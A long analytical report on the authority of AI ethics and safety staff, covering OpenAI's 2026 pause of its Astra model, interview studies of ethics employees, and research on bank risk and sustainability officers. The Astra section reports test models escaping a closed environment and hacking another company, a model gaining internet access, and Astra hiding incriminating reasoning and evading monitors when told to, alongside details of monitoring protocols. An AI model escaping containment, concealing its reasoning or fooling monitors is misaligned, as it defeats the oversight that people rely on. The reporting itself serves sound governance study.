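Investors also had a financial reason to fear the emotional dependence that the council had warned about. At least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that week OpenAI listed them for investors among the main risks to its business. The financial risk probably gave the council's warning more weight, but investors could have learned about the lawsuits without the warning.

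### How OpenAI slowed Astra

The Preparedness Framework covers only the most severe risks, so it did not apply to adult mode, but it clearly applied to Astra. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was already testing Astra's hacking ability, though Astra was not one of the models involved.

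A model reaches the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

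The slowdown took less than a month:

- **7 August.** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.
- **18 August.** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The pause covered the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold.
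- **28 August.** OpenAI restarted the large run under new security requirements.
- **1 September.** OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical, a first for the company, and judged its safeguards good enough for release. In tests, Astra had found new flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer.
- **3 September.** The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

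Users could notice some of the results. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI planned to give wider access later to people defending computer systems. Monitoring software could stop a task that looked unauthorised, and OpenAI warned that the software would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In tests using requests designed to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

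OpenAI released Astra with known problems. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI argued that Astra broke security rules less often overall and that most of these findings came from tests where people had told it to hide. A reviewer with a veto might have accepted that argument or asked for more time, but it isn't known whether any reviewer wanted to delay the release.

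The slowdown also shifted the burden of proof during training. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In most of the disputes at other companies, ethics staff had to persuade managers that a product was dangerous. At OpenAI, safety staff don't have to argue for a delay, because the work is supposed to stop unless someone can show that it is safe. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

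### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

OpenAI continued the work on Astra that met the new controls and paused the rest, though a literal reading of the framework would require it to halt all development. The company could argue that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that other passages in the framework allow development to continue with sufficient safeguards.

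Not For Private Gain made the stronger criticism that the safeguards should already have existed. The framework says OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but the company had not done so by the time it rated Astra. The campaign accused OpenAI of improvising its safeguards "at the moment of need". On 18 August OpenAI said it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework. The threshold triggered a response, but staff had to work out much of it while the model was on hold.

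The framework is also mostly voluntary. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with laws in California and Europe. Not For Private Gain described this second framework as weaker, because it omits the commitment to stop development at the Critical level and applies mainly to models that outsiders use. Breaking it can bring penalties under California law, but a safety employee who wanted to enforce the halt on Astra would have had to rely on the voluntary framework.

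### Who made the decision on Astra

OpenAI has not said who ordered the slowdown. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have made a recommendation, and Altman or his delegate would have decided. In a public explanation, Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' abilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

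eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that Glaese and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, presented the new safety measures to reporters. Both had research roles, and Glaese's now included safety. This suggests that research leaders supported the decision, but it doesn't prove that Glaese and Pachocki made it. It is also unclear whether the board's committee had any part in it.

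The company had several reasons to slow down. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Yet *Path to Astra* says OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face incident to make its systems more secure. The security failure was therefore a major reason for the two-week pause, and OpenAI might have paused even without a written threshold.

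The framework deserves more credit for the measures that applied only to Astra. On the day OpenAI announced its concern, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with software tools, not only training and testing. It did not require this for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated only High. This difference closely follows the framework, whereas embarrassment over Hugging Face would have been a reason to monitor both models.

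Government pressure seems to have been weaker. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Officials also reviewed Astra before its release, but the review was voluntary, and Altman called it a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The company may still have been trying to avoid compulsory rules.

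OpenAI had a competitive reason not to slow down. Days before it announced its training pause, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue. This makes it more credible that the delay was a sacrifice. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI saw defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so limiting Astra's hacking abilities to selected defenders also suited its sales plans.

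The written threshold probably made OpenAI act sooner and more openly. It is hard for a company to say nothing when test results appear to meet its own published definition of "Critical". The staff who ran those tests had influence because their results triggered a commitment OpenAI had already made. The public evidence does not support crediting the decision to any named ethics executive, and OpenAI only had to delay the product by weeks.

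### The argument over central and embedded teams

Chen defended the July reorganisation by saying that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development", which would give it "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A central team that sees a model shortly before release may find that the important choices were made months earlier and are hard to reverse. John Montgomery made a similar argument when Microsoft broke up its ethics and society team.

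The Next Web described another weakness of central teams: a company can file their warnings and do nothing about them. Embedded staff can raise a problem with the engineer who can fix it, and they learn things that outsiders miss. The engineers who tried to build adult mode, for example, discovered that the model produced illegal scenes, which the advisory council could not have found through discussion.

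Critics of the reorganisation reply that a safety team inside research is less independent and less able to delay a product. Tom's Guide called an independent team a "counterweight" to people whose job is to make models faster and more capable. Leike, who had led a team that OpenAI dissolved, told the Financial Times in August that the company was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products.

Glaese's job shows the critics' concern most clearly. If separate executives ran research and safety, a serious disagreement between the two would tend to reach Altman, and perhaps the board. When one executive runs both, she can settle it herself, and her superiors may never learn that anyone objected. She may well decide in favour of safety, but that depends on her judgement and on what her managers reward.

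The Astra delay counts somewhat in Chen's favour, since it came only weeks after the reorganisation and research leaders publicly defended the delay. But it was not a hard test of the arrangement, because the incident at Hugging Face had just given those leaders a reason to be cautious. Nobody has reported a case in which they wanted to launch a model and the safety staff beneath them refused.

OpenAI could embed safety researchers close to the models and still keep review independent by having a separate group decide whether their concerns were serious enough to stop a release. The Safety Advisory Group does part of this job but does not have the final say. The board's committee can stop a release, but it depends on the company for information. This arrangement works only if embedded staff can warn the committee without first getting their managers' approval.

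### New reviews and outside assessors

OpenAI added more formal checks that autumn. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. The aim is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. From 20 September to 1 October, the company again paused training and testing of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes reviews at each step as a model moves from research to use by employees and then to the public.

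Reviewing a model before employees use it is an improvement, because an AI system that can hack is dangerous inside the company too. OpenAI had already introduced a check on Astra's alignment that could block internal use. The value of the newer reviews depends on who can overrule them, and under the framework as it stood in September, that was still the chief executive or his delegate.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also announced the company's first "embedded assessors". They come from four outside organisations that study AI safety or the inner workings of models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Because OpenAI does not employ them, its managers can't dismiss them individually or hold back their promotions, but the company does control what they see.

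Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read employees' internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacted Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators had to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

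OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to people who were not on the list. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but the company would learn about the conversation before it began, which makes it harder for an employee to raise an unwelcome concern.

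## What interviews with ethics staff show about their influence

Most discussions between ethics employees and product managers never appear in company reports or newspapers. Since 2019, several groups of researchers have interviewed ethics employees anonymously. The employees said they could often identify a product's problems but had to persuade someone else to fix them. They were most successful when they could point to a law, a scandal or a defect that users would notice.

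### Whom the researchers interviewed

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) studied "ethics owners", whose job is to bring ethics into the work of many parts of a company. Rakova, Yang and colleagues, including Rumman Chowdhury, then still at Accenture, asked how companies organised such work in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "ethics entrepreneurs" for staff who have little formal power and try to change a company by persuasion. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) came closest to asking whether products changed.

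| Study | Interviews | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 | By mid-2019 | 15 team leaders or principals and two outspoken employees, at companies with more than 1,000 staff and offices in California |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | Late 2019 | Engineers, lawyers, product managers and others at 19 organisations; 21 lived in the United States |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Around 2022 | Mainly current and former ethics staff, plus four machine learning staff with other jobs |
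| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 | February to July 2023 | Engineers, product managers, researchers and others at eight companies, all in the United States |

The last three groups used semi-structured interviews, asking prepared questions and following up on the answers, then sorted the answers into themes. Metcalf and colleagues also used their own observations of the industry, including meetings of ethics owners.

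The participants chose to take part, and other participants had recommended many of them. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear, because frustrated employees may be more willing to talk, but those with the worst stories may have signed agreements not to.

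Most participants also ranked below the executives known outside their companies, and Ahlawat and colleagues deliberately left out legal and policy departments. The interviews are therefore much better evidence about the people who bring a concern to a meeting than about the executives who decide what to do about it. A senior executive may have won arguments that these employees never heard about.

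### Measuring harm and fixing it

The study by Ahlawat and colleagues had 26 participants from eight companies. Thirteen worked at the five companies that mainly sold software to other businesses, and 13 worked at the three that ran social media platforms. Eighteen participants worked at companies with at least 80,000 employees, and five of the 26 did their ethics work as contractors or volunteers.

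The researchers asked separately whether the ethics staff had got their methods adopted and whether those methods had changed products. The staff had much more success getting methods adopted. At one company, for example, they added a fairness measure to the system engineers used for A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users. A team testing a change could now see its effect on fairness beside its effect on the business, but one participant said it was harder to get people to act on the measure.

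Measuring a problem is easier than fixing it because measurement seldom conflicts with what the product team wants. A fix may delay the launch, remove a selling point or lower the metric managers use to judge the team. Twelve of the 26 participants said they saw little of how product teams made their final decisions, or that ethics was only one of many things those teams weighed.

One applied scientist's ethics team joined the preparations for a major launch three months before the product shipped. "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," the scientist recalled being told. "Do your best." The company already had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

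The instruction to "do your best" still left room for smaller changes. The same scientist described a dispute over a generative AI product, possibly the same one. The ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs because people could misuse them. The product team found the feature exciting and wanted to sell it, so it refused, but it accepted stricter limits on other parts of the system. Google's reviewers may have won similar concessions on Bard.

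This one scientist told several of the study's most vivid stories, including one about an ethics team that had no direct way to test the product as the public would use it and had to write programs to collect its outputs. The twelve participants who described having little control are better evidence of a general pattern than any of these stories.

The scientist did not want to take the final decision away from product managers either, and said that "ultimately this is the right way for it to be done", because a model also has to be useful and affordable. Several others saw their job as supplying good information. Some may hold this view because they have adjusted to having no power, but it is defensible, and it means that not everyone in these posts is asking for a veto.

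At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran at a machine learning conference, 13 groups of four to six people discussed how an imaginary company could improve. One of the resulting recommendations was to let people at different levels veto a project. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, and some came from universities, government and campaign groups, so not all of them would have had to work with the veto they proposed.

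### The arguments that moved product teams

The law was the most effective argument available to the staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed. Possible harm to society is hard to put in a product plan, but a regulator is an identifiable body that can fine the company and damage its reputation. One participant said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Some companies had set up whole teams for areas of legal risk, such as fairness in ad delivery, which was the subject of Meta's housing settlement.

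Staff also presented ethical problems as defects. A chatbot that invents facts or insults people loses customers, so fixing it helps the product team too. Kate (a pseudonym), whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers. She told them she was there to help them "make a better product". At social media companies, some staff looked for solutions that would keep people on the platform or even get them to use it more.

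Ethics staff had more power during crises such as elections, public unrest or bad publicity, when product teams accepted changes they would normally have resisted. An engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues that a method built during such a period to distinguish kinds of sensitive content had grown into a broader project. It fared better than Facebook's 2020 election measures, most of which the company soon withdrew.

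The same pattern existed before the generative AI boom. In late 2019, Rakova and colleagues found that organisations most often acted because of disastrous media attention. Some employees raised that risk in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. One company formed a full-time ethics team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to be deployed.

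When ethics staff get a product changed by pointing to a law or a scandal, they probably deserve more credit for when and how it changed than for the change itself. Someone still has to notice that a law applies and suggest a workable fix before a regulator or reporter gets involved.

### What these arguments leave out

A concern is unlikely to be addressed if it carries no legal risk and addressing it would hurt the product in some way. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Problems that affect few people are also unlikely to be addressed, for a similar reason. An engineer wanted to promote better local content about civic life, but the team that owned the product doubted that this "little sliver of content" would help it meet its main goals.

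Legal work can also displace a team's other work. One participant had worked on explaining algorithms to users until the team turned to compliance. The participant thought the team now served the company rather than its users.

Some fixes protect the company at the expense of the people they are supposed to help. If engineers block any output that contains certain words for a religious or ethnic group, the product is less likely to insult that group, but it also stops mentioning them. At one company, leaders wanted to cut civic and political content across the board to make the platform more entertaining, and information integrity staff had to argue that some of it was socially valuable.

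Ahlawat and colleagues call the outcome "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the most basic version of a product that a company can release. Their participants often narrowed a request before making it, because they expected the product team to refuse the full version. This makes their lack of power hard to see from outside, because an office that asks only for what it can get will have most of its requests granted.

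Metcalf and colleagues offer an explanation for why these arguments work and others don't. They found three beliefs that shaped the industry's approach to ethics:

- **Talented people deserve to be trusted.** Engineers often judged whether a harm was technically realistic, and could dismiss it if they thought it wasn't.
- **Technology can solve social problems.** This led companies to look for checklists and software tools, which can give the impression that someone has dealt with the ethics once the last box has a tick in it.
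- **The market rewards good products.** An executive worried that following rules its competitors ignored would put the company at a disadvantage.

Arguments about law, quality and crisis fit these beliefs because acting on them is expected to improve the product or reduce losses. One participant said that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a lot of it. The same beliefs don't support an argument that the company should give up revenue because a product treats people badly.

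### How staff get their way without authority

At many of these companies, nobody was required to tell the ethics staff what was in development, so they had to find out by getting to know engineers and product managers. They then had to find a team with the time and interest to work with them. Dave, a trust and safety employee in the study by Ali and colleagues, would ask which member of a team had the most influence and make sure that person heard his results. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, described having to send engineers reminders without sending too many.

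All this work could be lost when the company reorganised. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects his colleagues had already tried.

When ethics staff rely on goodwill, their help also goes to the teams that probably need it least. Siva, a director at a large technology company, had never consulted its fairness team and said that problems rarely came up because the company was "well-managed". Academics had repeatedly criticised the algorithms in his part of the business for racial bias. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI teams. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team at their own company. The sample is tiny, but few other studies asked the people ethics staff are trying to influence.

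When a release review is required, ethics staff don't have to go looking for products. Participants told Ahlawat and colleagues that reviews were optional at first, and ethics staff were "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. Later, with support from senior managers, the reviews became compulsory. A product team then had to submit a risk assessment and test results, which ethics staff and senior managers examined. Some managers spotted data that the team seemed to have selected to look good. The reviewers decided which problems the team had to fix before release and which could wait.

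Compulsory review helps because a team that expects it has to think about harms beforehand. But the scientist whose findings "didn't matter" worked at a company with such procedures. Review guarantees that someone will hear an objection, though the reviewers may still have no control over the launch date.

That is one reason staff look for an executive sponsor. A sympathetic vice president can give them more people, pay for new data and take their side against a product team. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would help if it meant delaying somebody else's launch. A sponsor may also leave, as Mira Murati did at OpenAI.

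Dave was once advised to get the chief executive to adopt a measure of ethics or fairness as one of the company's main targets, so that it would matter to managers who had no personal interest in it. But engineers would ask whether 80% or 85% was good enough, and often neither the law nor research gave an answer. An intern had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by limiting it, and never saw any.

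### What objecting can cost

Managers usually judge employees by launches, revenue or user numbers. An employee whose objection delays a launch hurts those results, and the harm the delay prevents is invisible. The company may benefit while the employee misses a promotion. Eleven of the 26 people interviewed by Rakova and colleagues did responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and some volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews.

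Dave had left an earlier employer, where he had started the ethics work, because he expected to be the one to discover a serious problem close to a launch and then have to act as a whistleblower without protection. Ayesha, who is Black, said the people most committed to the work often came from groups that had suffered discrimination, so they were more likely to take the risk of speaking up. Many participants in the study by Ali and colleagues mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. This is some evidence that her case worried ethics staff well beyond the team she had led.

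Budget cuts threaten all ethics staff, because their teams rarely own a product that earns money. A participant told Ahlawat and colleagues that the work "really can be wiped out overnight", and several participants lost their jobs before or after their interviews. Even where nobody is dismissed, the threat makes ethics staff less ambitious and leads product teams that used to cooperate to decide they can no longer spare the time. At one company, a senior ethics employee lost their job and a volunteer informally took over part of the work.

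Microsoft closed its ethics and society team while these interviews were under way, and other technology companies were also cutting staff. Employees interviewed in a year with fewer layoffs might have been less worried about their jobs. They would probably still have given a similar account of who made the decisions, since Ali and colleagues heard much the same thing earlier.

### The argument over privacy officers

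Companies appointed chief privacy officers well before they appointed ethics executives, and researchers disagree about what the privacy officers achieved. Bamberger and Mulligan give the more hopeful account in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, the first study of corporate privacy management in 15 years. They interviewed American chief privacy officers whom others in the field had named as leaders.

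Rakova and colleagues summarise the conditions that Bamberger and Mulligan thought made privacy officers effective. Privacy had to be on the board's agenda, one professional had to work across departments, and the business units needed expertise of their own. Vague laws could also give privacy officers more power, because companies relied on their judgement when it was unclear exactly what a regulator would demand.

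Bamberger and Mulligan later extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and Britain. In an interview with the law professor Solove, they said they had also spoken to regulators and to engineers at the same firms. In their book, *Privacy on the Ground*, they found that companies in countries with more detailed rules, such as France and Spain, tended to rely on compliance procedures and did less to build privacy into everyday work.

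In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2017) argued that privacy chiefs can set policies but cannot establish strong privacy norms throughout a company by themselves. In the published version, Waldman (2018) argued that privacy must also be a priority for the engineers who design the products. He is more sceptical in his later book, *Industry Unbound*. Technology companies have hired thousands of privacy staff, but according to the summary by Ahlawat and colleagues, Waldman thinks the companies constrain them so much that their work ends up helping the companies collect data.

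Waldman argues that vague laws help companies by letting them help define their own legal duties. European law, for instance, lets a company process personal data if it has a "legitimate interest", and the company's lawyers are the first to decide what that means. They write policies and set up reviews. Judges may begin by mentioning these arrangements, then treat them as relevant to whether the company obeyed the law, and finally accept them as proof that it did.

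The two sides differ partly because they sought evidence from different people. Bamberger and Mulligan started with officers whom their peers admired, so they probably found companies where the job worked unusually well. Waldman focused on engineers, who are more likely to know whether a policy reached a product. Both accounts could be true of the same company, because a privacy chief could take part in board discussions while an engineer there never heard anyone mention privacy.

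Bamberger and Mulligan also judge success by an officer's resources and freedom of action, while Waldman judges it by the effect on design. Waldman's test is better for assessing what reached users, although interviews alone can't show what a product would have been like without the officer.

The AI interviews partly support Waldman's view of vague laws. Ethics staff got results when a lawyer could name a definite requirement, and many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted clearer legal standards, though they worried about rules that ignored differences between products. But Bamberger and Mulligan's findings in France and Spain suggest that detailed rules can produce a lot of paperwork. The effect may depend on what the rules specify. The numerical targets in Meta's housing settlement left the company less to define than a duty to carry out a review would have.

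### What later studies add

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025 and found that responsible AI work had become more professional. Since 2023, researchers have more often described specialised jobs, regular tests and internal audits. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Some companies now count good model documentation towards employees' performance targets, which partly addresses the complaint that nobody rewards this work.

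The staff's bargaining position seems to have improved less. More than 120 of the papers, old and new, mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Teams remain understaffed, and boards that review algorithms are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority. The number of papers does not measure how many companies have these problems, especially since many researchers set out to study obstacles. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, part of the industry they are reviewing, though their conclusions are critical of it.

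*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a newer study of a single organisation, supports Waldman's point about engineers. The researchers had planned to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits. After sitting in on meetings and talking to governance staff, developers and data scientists, they concluded that the more urgent problem was that the technical staff felt little connection to the process and resisted it, which a better checklist would not have done much to change.

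There is less research on the newest AI companies. Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed concern older systems that make predictions, and only nine of the 161 included participants from Asia. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and the stakes may change how people make decisions. Interviews there could establish, for example, how much OpenAI's testers had to argue before the company delayed Astra. By mid-2023, participants were already telling Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams were racing to add generative AI and sometimes hid release dates from the ethics staff.

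## What gives comparable officers real authority

Interviews can show how ethics staff try to persuade their colleagues, but not how much difference the staff make. Researchers have better data on chief risk officers at banks and diversity staff at large employers, who were in place long before technology companies had ethics executives. Studies of these older posts have measured bank losses and who became a manager after the appointments. In banking, the officer's power seems to have mattered more than the existence of the post. Banks with powerful risk officers did better in the crisis of 2007 and 2008, but banks that appointed a risk officer tended to buy more of the riskiest new products.

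### Three studies of bank risk officers

A chief risk officer is supposed to stop a bank from losing more than it can afford on its loans and trades. After the financial crisis, many people blamed the losses on weak risk management (Ellul, 2015, *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*). Researchers then examined whether the banks that had taken risk management seriously had done better.

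Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* that US banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. They measured performance by return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) and by what an investor would have earned from buying a bank's shares at the start of the crisis and holding them. Their sample had up to 372 banks, depending on the test. More familiar signs of good governance mostly did not predict better results.

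This is what one would expect, because a chief executive who had promised investors growth in 2006 had little reason to pass on a warning about mortgages, and a risk officer who could report to no one else could do nothing about that. But the study covers a single crisis, and both of its measures concern the bank's owners, who can be protected even when borrowers lose their homes.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured power more broadly, using a Risk Management Index. Its components included whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and share returns, and lower tail risk (smaller losses on their worst days)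 during it. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have lower tail risk and higher profits the next.

In an earlier version of the paper, which covered the 74 largest listed American bank groups, Ellul and Yerramilli found that high-scoring banks had held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). This suggests how the officers reduced losses, since their banks had bought less of what later collapsed.

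The index adds rank, pay and committee work together, so a bank that wants to copy the successful ones can't tell which of these to change. Pay is also an ambiguous sign of power. A bank might pay its risk officer well because the officer has influence, or because nobody would otherwise take a job without it.

The third study is much less encouraging. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, asked why banks' holdings of new, complex and untested derivatives rose sharply after many banks had appointed chief risk officers. Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017) reports that the study covered the 157 largest US banks and found that those with a risk officer were far more likely to be overexposed to the riskiest new derivatives.

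Pernell and her colleagues suggest that one reason was the aim the risk officers brought with them, to maximise "risk-adjusted returns", or profit relative to the risk taken. If a derivative is nearly riskless according to the bank's model, its risk-adjusted return looks excellent, and the officer recommends buying more. Pernell told the University of Toronto that risk managers had played up their ability to increase profits rather than to reduce risk.

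The other reason is that the appointment made everyone else less careful. Once a bank has a senior executive for risk, the head of a trading desk may assume that the executive is dealing with it. The researchers call this "organizational licensing", after the psychological finding that people who have just done something virtuous feel freer to behave badly.

The study is weaker evidence of how the derivatives affected the banks, because it counts holdings, not losses. Causation may also run the other way, since a bank that planned to expand into derivatives had good reason to hire someone who understood them.

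### How the bank studies fit together

The simplest explanation is that Pernell and her colleagues studied whether a bank had a risk officer, while the other two studies measured how much power the officer had. Both results can come from the same banks. Suppose 60 banks have no risk officer and hold an average of $4 billion in risky derivatives. Another 30 have an officer with little power and hold $8 billion each, because their traders have stopped worrying about risk. Ten have a powerful officer and hold $3 billion each. The 40 banks with an officer then average $6.75 billion, well above the banks without one, even though the banks with powerful officers hold the least.

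How the officers saw their job also matters. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of risk officers in banks, found that some wanted to be an influential expert voice in big decisions, while others wanted to build risk measures into the way the bank judged performance. In related work, Mikes contrasts risk departments that are enthusiastic about measurement with sceptical ones, which prefer to give top managers expert opinions and alternative scenarios. Pernell's account seems to describe enthusiasts, who would have been less likely than sceptics to ask what would happen if the model was wrong.

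The two studies also measured different outcomes, but that doesn't fully explain their different findings. A bank could in principle hold more derivatives and still lose less if its risk officer chose them well. But Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with strong risk management traded fewer derivatives, so the officers in the two studies do seem to have behaved differently.

If this reading is right, appointing a weak officer can be worse than appointing nobody. None of the three studies tested this directly, because none compared banks with no officer, a weak officer and a strong one as the example does.

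### Diversity staff

Larger employers in the United States must report to the government every year how many women and members of ethnic minorities they employ, and in what kinds of job. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, a 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, combined these reports for 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when the employers had adopted various diversity measures, and checked whether the make-up of management changed afterwards.

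"Best Practices or Best Guesses?" compares three approaches to increasing diversity in management. Some employers made somebody responsible for results, through diversity staff, a committee or a written plan with goals. Others tried to reduce managers' bias with training and evaluations, and others set up mentoring and networks for women and minorities. Making somebody responsible led to the broadest gains. After an employer appointed full-time diversity staff, the odds of holding a management job rose by 11% for white women, 13% for Black women and 14% for Black men. Committees raised the odds more for women, by 19% for white women and 27% for Black women.

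These changes are smaller than they sound. At a company with 1,000 managers, 20 of them Black women, a 13% rise in the odds would bring the number to 22 or 23. That is a real difference, but people working there might not notice it.

Training had the least effect, and it worked better where the employer had also made someone responsible. Psychologists have a plausible explanation, which is that people correct for their own biases when they expect someone to review their decisions. A manager who has taken a course on fair promotion may forget it within a month, but is more likely to remember it if a colleague will ask why the shortlist contains only men.

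Kalev and colleagues followed the same workplaces for years, so their results don't depend on comparing a progressive company with a backward one. But they relied on employers' memories for when diversity programs were adopted, and an employer can improve its figures by calling more jobs "management". The data also don't show whether the new managers had as much authority as the old ones.

Diversity staff also had to adapt when the Reagan administration cut back enforcement of anti-discrimination law in the early 1980s. American companies had hired specialists in that law during the 1970s, when the government was enforcing it actively but had left its requirements vague. According to Kelly and Dobbin's *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, the specialists' programmes survived partly because the specialists began to present them as good for business. This kept the staff employed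 but changed what they could argue for, much as ethics staff now find it easier to talk about better products than about fairness.

### Sustainability officers

Chief sustainability officers are probably the closest match for ethics executives, because they too deal with harm to people outside the company. Fu, Tang and Chen (2020), in *Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (Ir)responsibility*, studied large American companies in the S&P 500 from 2005 to 2014. They treated good and bad conduct separately, so giving to a museum could not offset polluting a river.

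Fu and colleagues theorized that managers have limited attention and that a sustainability officer directs some of it to social problems, mainly to the things that are going wrong. The results largely supported this. Companies with such an officer had more good conduct and less bad conduct, and the link was stronger for bad conduct. The study also found stronger effects in industries that the public blames for harm and in companies whose board had a sustainability committee. The committee result resembles the finding about bank risk officers who report to the board.

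Good and bad conduct are hard to measure because outside raters have to rely heavily on company disclosures and press reports. A sustainability officer who writes better reports, or who handles complaints before they reach a newspaper, could improve the rating without changing what the company does.

*The Influence of Corporate Sustainability Officers on Performance* (Peters, Sanchez and Romi, 2018), however, examined companies' sustainability performance after they created the post of sustainability officer and concluded that it may be more symbolic than substantive. The two studies are hard to reconcile completely. Sustainability officers may be better at preventing scandals than at raising overall performance. If so, whether the post appears effective depends on which of these a researcher measures.

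### Companies that already care

All of these studies face the same objection. Companies choose whether to appoint an officer and how much power to give them, and a company that already cares about a problem is likely to choose a stronger officer. Suppose a cautious bank's directors turn down risky mortgages and also ask the risk officer to report to them. The bank does better in the crisis than a reckless one, and a researcher sees that its officer reported to the board. Having the reckless bank's officer report to its board might have changed nothing.

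Ellul and Yerramilli used each bank's score from before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused the appointments. But the directors' caution also predated the crisis and could explain both the score and the losses. Kalev and colleagues followed the same workplaces over time, which removes the effect of any constant difference between them. This method can't account for a new chief executive who arrives determined to promote more women, hires diversity staff, and would have promoted the women without that staff.

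The bias can also make officers look worse than they are. Companies often create these posts after a scandal, so a researcher may find powerful officers at the companies with the biggest problems. Salesforce, for example, created its ethics office after staff protests.

Research suggests that companies appoint such officers for mixed reasons. *Catch Up with the Good and Stay Away from the Bad* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that chief executives appoint sustainability officers partly in response to competitors, because a rival's good works threaten to win public approval at their expense. *Out of character* (2020), a study of Fortune 500 companies, found that companies were more likely to copy an executive post in corporate social responsibility when a conservative chief executive had created it, although earlier work had linked such commitments to liberal chief executives. A company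 that copies its rivals may not care much about the problem to begin with, which makes selection less of a worry, but it may also have little interest in giving the officer any power.

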